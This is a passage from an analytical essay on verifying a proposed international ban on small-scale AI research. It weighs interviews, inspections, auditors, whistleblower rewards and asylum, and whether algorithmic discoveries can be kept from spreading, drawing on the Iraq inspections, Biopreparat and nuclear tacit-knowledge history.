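Researchers who lose their jobs because of a ban may be tempted to continue in secret. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) as a precedent. It opened in 1994, after the collapse of the Soviet Union, to keep Soviet nuclear researchers employed on peaceful work and in contact with scientists abroad, so that they would have less reason to sell their skills to countries seeking nuclear weapons. The centre grew out of the Nunn-Lugar programme, which the United States created in 1991 to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons of mass destruction. A 1992 American law also offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons or other high technology.

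The ISTC, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for monitoring where researchers work, is a better precedent for offering them other work. A funded scientist has a known project and foreign colleagues who may notice an unexplained absence, but neither reveals work done at home. It is also hard to measure how much weapons work such funding prevents, because nobody can observe what the scientists would have done without it.

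AI researchers would be more expensive. *AI Sovereignty* reports that companies have offered the most sought-after researchers packages worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A public programme couldn't match that, but it wouldn't have to if the ban also stopped companies from making such offers. Paying 5,000 people $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year, and paying all 70,000 conference attendees the same amount would cost $35 billion.

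Money would appeal most to former company researchers who want a legal, interesting job. It would have less influence on people who work on AI for ideological reasons. A government running its own secret project could pay its researchers as well, and might hide their salaries within the official programme.

### What can an interview uncover?

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge interviews likely to be effective and note that they have strong precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit, and nuclear inspectors can question operators when looking for undeclared material. Under the AI treaty, interviewers would ask researchers whether they had done any restricted work since the rules took effect.

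Persistent questioning can succeed even when a government has ordered its officials to keep quiet, as inspectors found in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. A former inspector describes an Iraqi official who was under such orders in an interview published by PNNL, the American laboratory that tested career tracking on reactor scientists. After many discussions, the inspectors learned that Iraqi workers had moved the country's spent reactor fuel during the bombing to water-filled pools on a farm between Baghdad and the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha.

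Those inspectors knew that the fuel existed and that it had to be somewhere. An AI interviewer may have no missing object to ask about. A researcher who has done nothing wrong and one who is lying will both deny doing banned work, so a single denial is worth little. Interviews become more informative when a project involves many people. Suppose that each member who faces questioning has a 2% chance of giving something away, independently of the others. For a project with n members, the chance that at least one does so is:

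P = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance is 87% with 100 members, 45% with 30, and only 6% with three. Coaching would lower these figures, because members who had rehearsed the same story would be less likely to contradict one another. The calculation also assumes that every member is on the list of people to interview.

Interviews should therefore work best on established developers, which employ hundreds of researchers whose accounts inspectors can compare. They could also expose a large state project if interviewers could speak to its staff in private, but that may be hard because the draft lets a researcher's home government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. A government hiding a project could listen to every answer. Interviewers questioning a small private group would have the home government's support, but they would first have to work out whom to question.

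Scher suggests adding lie detection. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take polygraph tests, but Scher, citing a 2003 review by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, says scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. As with sorting papers, screening is difficult because violators are rare. If a test were right 85% of the time for liars and honest people alike, and ten of 5,000 researchers were working on a secret project, it would flag eight or nine of the ten along with nearly 750 innocent people. Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify further inquiries. Polygraphs might be more useful for questioning a few company or state officials whom other evidence already connects to a project.

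Undercover police could also offer researchers illegal work or ask chip owners for hardware. Scher proposes these sting operations mainly to catch people who accept, but they would also make people suspect that any genuine offer was a trap. This could hinder a state or private project that had to recruit strangers, though a team of old friends would not need to answer such offers.

This scrutiny would fall mostly on innocent people, and recent American investigations of Chinese-born researchers suggest how it might harm them. Sheehan and Zhuang write that several high-profile indictments frightened the researchers' communities but that many of the cases later collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the American government. Some engineers and researchers said customs officers had searched their devices or those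 of friends and colleagues. Most of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced nevertheless stayed in the country. A regime that lasted for decades would still need the same people to answer questions honestly, and they might be less willing if earlier interviews had led to false accusations.

### Searches and surprise inspections

A search can produce evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Scher points out that researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, so they often leave notes, code and results. Police who searched the home or office of a private researcher with eight legal chips could find proof that the researcher had used them for banned experiments. They could find similar proof at a company if they knew which team to search. In both cases, they would first need enough evidence to get a warrant.

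A foreign government can't count on local police, who might protect a national project or warn its staff. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve warrants. Iraq is again the clearest example of what access to documents can achieve. In September 1991, acting on intelligence from a member state, inspectors found papers showing that Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme, which it had always denied. In a second PNNL interview, a former inspector recalls that Iraqi officials trapped the team in a car park because it refused to leave without the documents. The IAEA's *Photo Gallery 3, Inspection Findings 1991-1998* says that the standoff lasted three days and ended when Iraq let the inspectors leave with the papers.

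The inspectors had unusually strong powers because Iraq had just lost a war and the UN Security Council had ordered it to give them access. Countries that join a treaty voluntarily may agree to less access. The CWC lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" at any place in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever demanded one. One likely reason is that a demand amounts to a public accusation, which would embarrass the accuser if inspectors found nothing.

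The AI treaty borrows the idea in Article X but makes it harder to use:

1. A state presents credible information about a suspected site and asks for an inspection.
2. The Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, has to approve the request by consensus.
3. The host country has to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch it and inspect people and vehicles that leave.
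4. A team that both the accusing and the accused country have approved carries out the inspection.

Inspectors could carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. A million missing H100s could fill 62,500 clusters of 16 chips, and inspectors would need more than 3,000 years to visit them all at that rate. Challenge inspections are therefore useful only for checking a specific lead.

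The procedure should work best on a hidden data centre, which nobody could empty in a day without being seen. It could also help with a private project that a foreign intelligence service had found before the host government did. It would be weaker against a small state laboratory. Watching the exits might stop staff from removing equipment, but it wouldn't stop them from deleting files, and the inspectors might find only legal chips. A bigger problem is that the draft requires consensus, so either the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory.

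### Auditors inside declared laboratories

Inspectors would have much better access to organisations that had declared themselves. The treaty would let them station auditors in some of these, such as former AI laboratories and projects whose legal work resembles banned research. The United States has kept permanent inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978, and each plant has two. They watch daily operations rather than relying on occasional visits.

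An auditor in an AI laboratory would have more trouble spotting a violation, because telling banned experiments from permitted ones would require reading the code. If one specialist auditor could follow the work of 20 researchers, monitoring 5,000 researchers would require 250 auditors.

Scher proposes automated review for this task too, covering all the code at a high-risk organisation and its experiment logs and research documents. The code can show what an experiment is for even if its power use looks legal, and the review would catch small tests below the threshold for reviewing training runs.

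Inspectors would have to be sure that the company submitted all its code and that nobody had manipulated the reviewing system. The system would also need to recognise a new method without mistaking routine changes for research. If it wrongly flagged 1% of changes at a laboratory that made 1,000 a day, inspectors would receive ten false alarms daily.

Software on work computers could record what employees do, and secure rooms without personal devices could make evasion harder. Intelligence agencies and their contractors already work under similar conditions. A cheaper option is to require companies to keep records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs for inspectors to examine on request. A cryptographically signed log would make the code's history harder to alter later. But even strict controls cover only declared workplaces, so an employee could remember an idea and test it on a computer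 at home.

Signed statements would cost even less. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions periodically declare that their organisation is not doing or planning any banned research. American law already requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. At a law-abiding company, an AI declaration would force managers to find out what their teams were doing, and requiring several signatures would make it harder for one person to hide a project.

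A state that has decided to cheat would sign a false declaration. In April 1991, Iraq declared that it had no prohibited nuclear material, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Eight days later, it admitted to having only what it had reported before the war and a peaceful research programme. Inspections then contradicted both statements. Declarations are also useless against private researchers who have never declared themselves, as are auditors, code review and office surveillance.

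### Can a state prove that it has no secret project?

If the United States opened its company laboratories and let Chinese inspectors interview thousands of researchers, China could still suspect that the real work was taking place inside a military base. Barnett warns that even an honest state may refuse to open such sites.

A state would have genuine reasons to refuse inspections. An inspector looking for AI research might also learn about weapons, codes or weak points in the country's defences. Iraqi officials repeatedly accused UN inspectors of spying. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that, during the car-park standoff, the nuclear team sent its findings to the US State Department by satellite telephone, and that Iraq's deputy prime minister then called the team's leader, David Kay, a CIA agent. A state that wanted to obstruct inspections could use such an incident as an excuse,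 but it might also alarm an honest state.

The draft treaty tries to make inspections acceptable by allowing more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive facilities. This protects military secrets, but foreign inspectors would see least where a government could most easily hide a project. Better analysis doesn't remove this conflict. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that AI tools able to detect more violations from the same records could also extract more secrets from them.

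The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1963 when negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some events would require a visit. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the Americans asked for seven. Daley argues that these numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept rather than a technical finding. Inspections offered reassurance but also opportunities for espionage. The two countries couldn't agree on a complete ban, so the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests and covered only tests they could verify without visits. A similar compromise on AI research would leave classified laboratories unchecked, including the covert state projects that the AI treaty's drafters fear most.

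## Would insiders report a secret project?

Even on a military base closed to foreign inspectors, a secret project needs people who know about it. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among ways to find covert projects, ahead of intelligence gathering, interviews and searches, based on his informal judgement of costs and benefits. An insider can reveal a project that leaves no trace in satellite images or sales records. A reporting channel intrudes much less on innocent researchers than surveillance does, and it needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could have one running within a year.

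Insiders can also protect the technical checks. A state that wanted to tamper with monitoring devices or swap a chip design would need engineers to do it, and any of them could report it, as Baker and colleagues point out. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, so a secret project of that size would depend on hundreds of people staying silent. A handful of carefully chosen researchers would be much less likely to leak, and a project run mostly by AI systems would involve very few people who could report it.

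### What a reporting channel needs

Insiders can report banned work only if they know it is banned. In a large project, managers can divide the work so that few people see its purpose, or describe it as permitted research. Scher therefore wants the authorities to explain the rules to researchers and, at the same time, tell them where to report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read, in confidence, some of their employer's declarations to inspectors, because employees can't spot a false declaration without seeing it.

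Insiders may also stay silent because a superior ordered the project. Scher proposes that national leaders publicly call secret AI development a serious offence, even when a superior has ordered it. He cites as precedent a 1973 directive from James Schlesinger, then head of the CIA, telling all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

Insiders also need a safe way to report. A state laboratory may monitor its researchers' phones and computers, so Scher and Thiergart call for channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors. If everyone has to attend, a meeting doesn't single anyone out. Official interviews could also give insiders a chance to report.

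Finally, somebody has to act on the report. Frederic Whitehurst, who worked in the FBI's crime laboratory, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997 about the laboratory's unsound forensic methods. They ignored him, as Grimes (2016) recounts in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. Under the draft treaty, a report about a hidden American or Chinese laboratory could similarly go uninvestigated, since either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would still know about the project and could respond with sanctions or diplomatic pressure.

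### Thirty people who spoke up

Most of what is known about whistleblowers comes from outside AI. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and the website of the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and the wrongdoing.

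Whistleblowers have a reason to present their motives as noble. To allow for this, Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and looked at colleagues who had known about the wrongdoing but kept quiet. They marked a question as unclear if the sources didn't settle it.

| Factor | Effect | Clearly present | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | Encouraged reporting | 26 of 30 | 4 |
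| A grudge | Encouraged reporting | 10 | 9 |
| Money | Encouraged reporting | 8 | 0 |
| Protection or anonymity | Encouraged reporting | 8 | 3 |
| Social pressure | Discouraged reporting | 14 | 9 |
| Fear of retaliation | Discouraged reporting | 13 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act | Discouraged reporting | 12 | 13 |
| Fear of legal consequences | Discouraged reporting | 5 | 13 |

The fear of retaliation was justified. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered some form of it, about half suffered career damage, and at least four received death threats. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their own organisation, though at least 83% had gone to outsiders by their final report. In a secret AI project, an internal complaint would warn the leaders before any inspector heard of it.

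The study can't show how likely an insider is to speak up, because it includes only people whose reports had an effect and has no separate sample of people who stayed silent. It also favours famous cases, which probably explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity. Almost three-quarters of the cases were American, and most involved organisations with more than 10,000 employees, so they are a poor guide to how five friends or the staff of a military laboratory in an authoritarian country would behave.

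Moral conviction could also discourage reporting. Scher and colleagues hope that people inside a secret project will report it because they fear superintelligence. This is plausible for an engineer whom a government has assigned to the work, but a rogue researcher who thinks the ban is wrong may keep the secret out of equally strong conviction.

### The arithmetic of secrecy

The earlier calculation for interviews also works for the whole life of a project. If each of n members has a chance p of exposing it in any one year, the chance of exposure over t years is:

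P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

If each member independently has a 1% chance per year of exposing the project, a three-year project has a 14% chance of exposure with five members, 78% with 50 and almost 100% with 500. The 1% is only an illustration, and the results depend heavily on it.

Grimes, a physicist then at Oxford, tried to estimate p from real scandals. He wanted to show that enormous hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would have come out long ago. He used three secrets that insiders had exposed: the FBI's bad forensics, the internet surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed at the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. For N people and t years, this gives a lower limit on p:

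p > 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N)

The NSA case, which involved 30,000 people over six years, implies a leak rate of about four in a million per person per year. The Tuskegee case implies nearly the same rate. The FBI case, which involved 500 people over six years, implies a rate of 245 in a million. The table shows the results of putting Grimes's lowest and highest values into the simple formula for a three-year project.

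| Members | p = 1% (illustration) | p = 0.0245% (Grimes, highest) | p = 0.0004% (Grimes, lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 0.4% | 0.006% |
| 50 | 78% | 4% | 0.06% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 31% | 0.6% |

On Grimes's figures, a secret project of 50 researchers would very probably last three years. But he deliberately kept p low by counting each organisation's entire staff, to make his argument against hoaxes conservative. Hagen argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that only people who knew about the secret, or could have found out, should count. Only 28 of the FBI's 500 forensic staff analysed hair, the part of the scandal with the best-documented errors. Using 28 instead of 500 in Grimes's formula raises p to 0.44%, not far below the illustrative 1%.

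Hagen's other main objection is that Grimes's sample may make secrets look harder to keep than they are, because it includes only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that never did. Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith, who noticed that the three people who exposed these scandals were employees who had come across the wrongdoing but not taken part in it. A team of five researchers working at home has no uninvolved colleagues who could discover the project.

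Grimes also had to correct his mathematics. Critics attacked his equations in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) within days of publication. When the number of conspirators changed over time, he had multiplied the latest rate of exposure by the total time elapsed. In some of his graphs, the chance that a secret had come out therefore fell as conspirators died, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced this with a sum of the rates over the whole period:

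P(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)^N(s)] ds)

He had written that a one-off plot with ageing members would pass a 5% chance of exposure at about 650 people. The corrected figure was 1,328 people, for exposure within ten years. His estimates of p didn't change, because he had based them on a constant number of members. He used the lowest estimate again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

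All these formulas treat the members' decisions as independent, which is doubtful. Members of a project share a leader, beliefs and a fear of the same punishment, so they may all be likely to talk or all be unlikely to. Suppose in half of all 50-person projects each member has a 2% chance per year of exposing the secret, and in the other half nobody would ever talk. The average is still 1%, but the share of projects exposed within three years falls from 78% to 48%. Adding more members who would never talk to the second group of projects would not make exposure any more likely.

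Small, committed groups are the hardest to expose. The organisers can choose people they have known for years, and each member knows that the others would quickly work out who had talked. The work may also be short. If a team tests an idea on eight chips for two months, its members have little time to fall out or have second thoughts.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can also keep a very large project hidden. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy director, later said it had employed more than 30,000 people across dozens of sites at its peak.

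Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons program, but they had little proof. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. An algorithm that leaked from a laboratory would leave less evidence than the anthrax did.

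Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, was the first senior insider to reveal the programme. He defected to Britain during a trip to France in October 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat's founding. He told British intelligence that the programme was far larger than the West had believed and that its scientists were working on plague that antibiotics couldn't treat. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and described the production of anthrax, smallpox and plague for use as weapons.

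If each of Biopreparat's 30,000 employees had had a 1% chance of exposing the secret each year, about 300 would have done so in the first year. Applying Grimes's method to 30,000 people over 15 years gives each person a yearly chance of about 1.6 in a million, less than half his lowest estimate. Many employees made real medicines or saw only a small part of the work. But even if just 1,000 people understood what Biopreparat was for, the yearly chance per person is only about one in 21,000.

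The case also shows how a shared belief that a rival is cheating can keep people quiet. Alibek said he had been convinced that the United States was running its own secret programme, and that he changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991. Researchers in a covert AI project might stay silent for the same reason if their government told them that its rival was breaking the ban.

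Even with Pasechnik's testimony, Britain and the United States moved slowly. They raised the matter privately with the Soviet leadership in 1990, and their experts first visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, 15 months after the defection. Their hosts restricted access and denied everything. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia then agreed to further visits but never opened its military biological laboratories to the foreign teams. During a similar 15-month delay, a secret AI team could make and spread several discoveries.

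Soviet scientists had no protected way to report violations, rarely travelled abroad and risked execution for treason. A treaty that offered them a safe way out might have brought someone forward sooner, but it would still have depended on people like Pasechnik, who had to leave their country to speak.

### Paying for information

Rewards might persuade undecided insiders to report a secret project. Scher models them on the scheme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The scheme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

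Payments vary a lot from year to year. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC awarded over $255 million to 47 people, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Awards Over $60 Million to Whistleblowers*. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives a total of just over $60 million for 48 people. By August 2026, the SEC had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people in fiscal year 2026, according to Wang (2026) in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*. That fiscal year ended on 30 September with more than double the awards of the year before, according to Smoak (2026) in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*.

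Few tips earn a reward. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, some 12,000 of them from two people. Beri and Baker cite complaints that only 30 to 50 staff sort through the tips. An AI office would also need staff who could recognise a banned training method, and it would have to expect tips from rivals and former colleagues with a grudge.

Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, although results conflict on whether they weaken moral motives. Only four of their 30 whistleblowers used legal procedures that could have paid them, so their own cases provide little evidence about whether rewards work. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage than the SEC does, unless the fines are very large, because they may be giving up exceptionally well-paid careers. The reward should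 always be smaller than the fine, or a violator and an informer could break the law together, pay the fine and split the profit.

The SEC's formula ties rewards to the money it collects, which suits cases against companies that can pay large fines. Three academics with eight chips might have no money to collect, and a foreign government running a secret laboratory would be unlikely to pay. In one 2025 case, the SEC credited a whistleblower with substantially advancing an investigation but paid nothing because it had not yet collected any money. A research ban would need fixed rewards from public funds.

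A whistleblower reward program would also need a policy on accomplices who report. In a small secret project, everyone who can report it has probably taken part. In 2025, the SEC cut four awards because the whistleblowers had joined in or profited from the misconduct, and eight more because they had unreasonably delayed reporting. Such cuts may be fair in a fraud case, but under a research ban they would discourage the only people who know about the project from reporting it.

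Better incentives to report would help most with medium-sized projects. If rewards and protection tripled each member's yearly chance of reporting from 0.1% to 0.3%, the chance of exposure over three years would rise from 14% to 36% for a project of 50 people, and from 1.5% to 4.4% for a project of five.

### Asylum under Article X

The draft treaty relies more on protecting insiders than on paying them. In their notes on Article X, Scher and colleagues say that states could add financial compensation, but that this may look like paying citizens to betray their own countries. They are less cautious in their notes on Article IX, where they suggest offering money as well as asylum.

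Article X protects anyone who, in good faith, gives credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers, along with relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. States would have to prevent dismissal, blacklisting, prosecution, imprisonment and violence against them, and any contract that stopped them from reporting would be void. They could report anonymously to the treaty's technical body or to a member state. Member states would also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, with travel documents and safe transit.

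Scher and colleagues included these clauses because the nuclear inspection system has nothing similar. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not protect informants from government retaliation. The 1951 Refugee Convention covers people with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted", but states might have to amend it to clearly cover people who report an AI project. A more direct precedent is a 1949 US law that allows up to 100 defectors a year to enter the country, with their immediate families, if they are useful to US intelligence services. Beri and Baker recommend S visas, which the United States gives to foreign informants, and witness protection for people who face threats of violence.

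The draft could deter the whistleblowers it is meant to help. It orders the technical body to protect their identities, but another clause in the same article requires the body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. If a Chinese researcher reported a secret Chinese laboratory, the Chinese government would apparently get the report. Even with the name removed, the details might narrow the source to a few people. Going directly to the American government would be safer, but China would probably call that espionage. China would also have a seat on the council that decides whether it had mistreated the whistleblower.

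Article X also doesn't specify whether people who took part in banned research could be prosecuted for the research itself. Asylum might protect someone who escapes abroad, but a graduate student who wanted to leave a private project and stay in their own country would need a clear promise of immunity.

### What the law protects in late 2026

Small-scale AI research is not banned today, so an employee who reported it would usually be reporting something legal, and many whistleblower laws protect only people who report law-breaking. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for employees of frontier AI companies. The section forbids employers to punish workers for reporting a breach of any law, either to the government or within the company. If the United States banned small-scale AI research,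 the section would immediately protect Californian employees who reported it.

California has since added SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 10,000 times the level at which the draft treaty would start monitoring training runs. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report breaches of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who tests new optimisers would usually not qualify, and neither would anyone at a start-up with eight chips.

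The European Union's general whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for Article X. However, the AI Act exempts research and development on AI models before they reach the market, and it doesn't apply to systems built solely for military or national security purposes. The whistleblower rules therefore don't cover small private experiments or covert state projects.

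The United States has federal whistleblower laws for particular industries, such as railways and food, but none that covers private employees in general. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, which does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Without such a law, companies can discourage reporting through confidentiality agreements. In 2024, it emerged that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the clause, but LawAI points out that the law that allowed it hasn't changed.

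Trade secrets are another difficulty, because a useful report about banned research may have to describe the method. Since 2016, American law has let people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection does not cover disclosures to foreign inspectors or international bodies. Congress would have to change the law before an American engineer could safely describe a banned method to the treaty's technical body.

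## Can a discovery be kept from spreading?

Even if an insider's report gets through and inspectors learn exactly which training method a secret team has found, the method may still spread. Inspectors can arrest the team and seize its chips, but they can't make anyone who has already read or heard about the method forget it.

Barnett thinks governments could recover from a failure of chip monitoring, but he considers continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse. Scher suggests securing the algorithms and data that AI companies hold now. He expects this to delay banned projects at first, because outsiders would have only what they could learn from open-source developers, perhaps several months behind the frontier. Even with this security, no one could be sure that those projects had made no progress since.

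### Four routes out of a laboratory

A paper transfers an idea along with evidence that it works. The evidence can matter more, because readers then know that copying the idea is worth the effort. Taking down a preprint doesn't remove copies already downloaded. Only a review before publication can stop an idea from spreading this way, although researchers also slow the spread by leaving out details.

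Someone who receives the code for a new method can run it without understanding it. The code for a new optimiser may take up only a few kilobytes, small enough to email. Companies can restrict who opens such files and log every download, and hosting sites can delete public copies, but a leak at Meta suggests that these controls can fail quickly. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum, even though the files were many million times larger than an optimiser.

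People can pass on hints in conversation, such as which approach worked or which ones another laboratory has abandoned. Even a short hint can be enough, as "Use a smaller network and more text" would have conveyed most of the Chinchilla correction. Reviewers can't screen conversations in advance, so an authority would have to limit how many people know anything worth repeating and threaten to punish those who repeat it. Restricting knowledge like this also slows permitted research.

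A researcher usually takes months to change jobs, but brings the new employer skills that could never have been written down. Governments can limit these moves with travel restrictions, as China does, and employers can limit them with contracts. California refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, so an AI researcher there can join a competitor within days of leaving a company. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing staff not to work for competitors for up to a year.

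### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

The best reason to expect containment to work is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) studied how this knowledge spread among physicists building a new gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated the laser early in 1968 and kept it classified for two years. Once the Canadians announced it, other laboratories wanted their own. The equipment was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

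Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, and interviewed their staff and those of five North American laboratories. Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded relied on visits, telephone calls and staff who moved between laboratories. Four of the 12 transfers of knowledge he traced involved people moving for a long period. Even a visit where the hosts hid nothing could fail, because the hosts didn't know which parts mattered. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but couldn't get it to run and gave up.

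Some of the missing knowledge was odd, such as the fact that the electrodes' curved shape did not have to be precise. One laboratory believed that it had to machine the curve very precisely, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000 as a result. Electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates worked at another laboratory, and pieces of aluminium banister rail worked at an American one.

Physicists withheld some details deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains enough to prove success but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and visitors rarely knew what to ask. If competition alone made scientists this guarded, a legal ban could presumably make them more guarded.

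But Collins's evidence comes from the first years of a new device, when its inventors held contradictory theories of how it worked. A later article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making the special tools. An American team set out to follow it, though they began by phoning the authors. Knowledge that seems tacit at first may just not have been written down yet.

### Could people forget how to build a nuclear weapon?

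MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if nobody designed a bomb for about two generations, the skill would die with the last designers. Their successors would have drawings and equations but would have to reinvent much of the rest. The article, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on wartime history, the spread of the bomb and interviews with nearly 50 people from weapons laboratories.

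Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote in 1942 that about six theorists could probably solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. Most of the physics was known when it opened, and most of the extra people worked on practical problems, such as casting explosives without bubbles and setting them off at the same instant. Decades later, bomb designers said that a new colleague took five years to become useful, and one had tried and failed to write a classified textbook.

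If drawings were enough, later programmes should have been much faster than the first. The dates that MacKenzie gives suggest otherwise.

| Country | Help with the design | Start | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 1942 | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | Detailed drawing and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs | 1945 | 1949 |
| United Kingdom | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | 1947 | 1952 |
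| France | None known | 1955 | 1960 |
| China | Some data that Soviet advisers left behind | About 1955 | 1964 |

The Soviet and British teams tried to copy the American plutonium bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. According to American officials, Pakistan later received a complete, tested Chinese design and still needed several years to master it.

These dates overstate the effect of missing skill. Every country in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that nobody can say how long the design would have taken if the material had been available. Many of the designers they interviewed wanted to keep testing weapons, which gave them a reason to stress the value of experience, although colleagues who favoured a test ban agreed that experience was valuable. Three of the four countries that later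 moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb did so faster than the United States had.

Dennis offers a cleaner comparison in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. America's second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, opened in 1952 with access to the documents from Los Alamos, yet its first two test bombs fizzled. The comparison is still imperfect, because Livermore had deliberately chosen a new kind of bomb instead of copying a proven one. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" that won't stop a determined state.

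Livermore later tested whether people without access to secrets could design a nuclear weapon. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the lab asked young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to produce a credible design using only unclassified sources. They finished one in about three years, and officials reportedly told them that it would have worked. But they never had to cast the explosives or machine the plutonium, and MacKenzie and Spinardi found that both designing and building a weapon take tacit skill.

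The two sociologists also accept that the bomb, if its design were forgotten, would be easier to invent a second time, because the new designers would know that it was possible and could borrow skills from nuclear power and other industries. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) accordingly treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside changes to its materials and institutions.

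### Is a training method more like a laser or a recipe?

Training a very large model does resemble building the laser. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of faulty hardware. Engineers had to keep it going and work out whether a strange result came from a broken chip or a bad idea. Such judgement seems scarce, since David Luan of Amazon would trust few people with a huge computing budget.

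A small AI experiment is much easier to reproduce. Someone who downloads a new optimiser has no physical details to work out, such as the length of electrodes. The program runs the same way on their chips as on the inventor's, apart from small numerical differences, and they can check the result in an afternoon. Choosing good settings still takes experience, but the inventor can include them in the same file.

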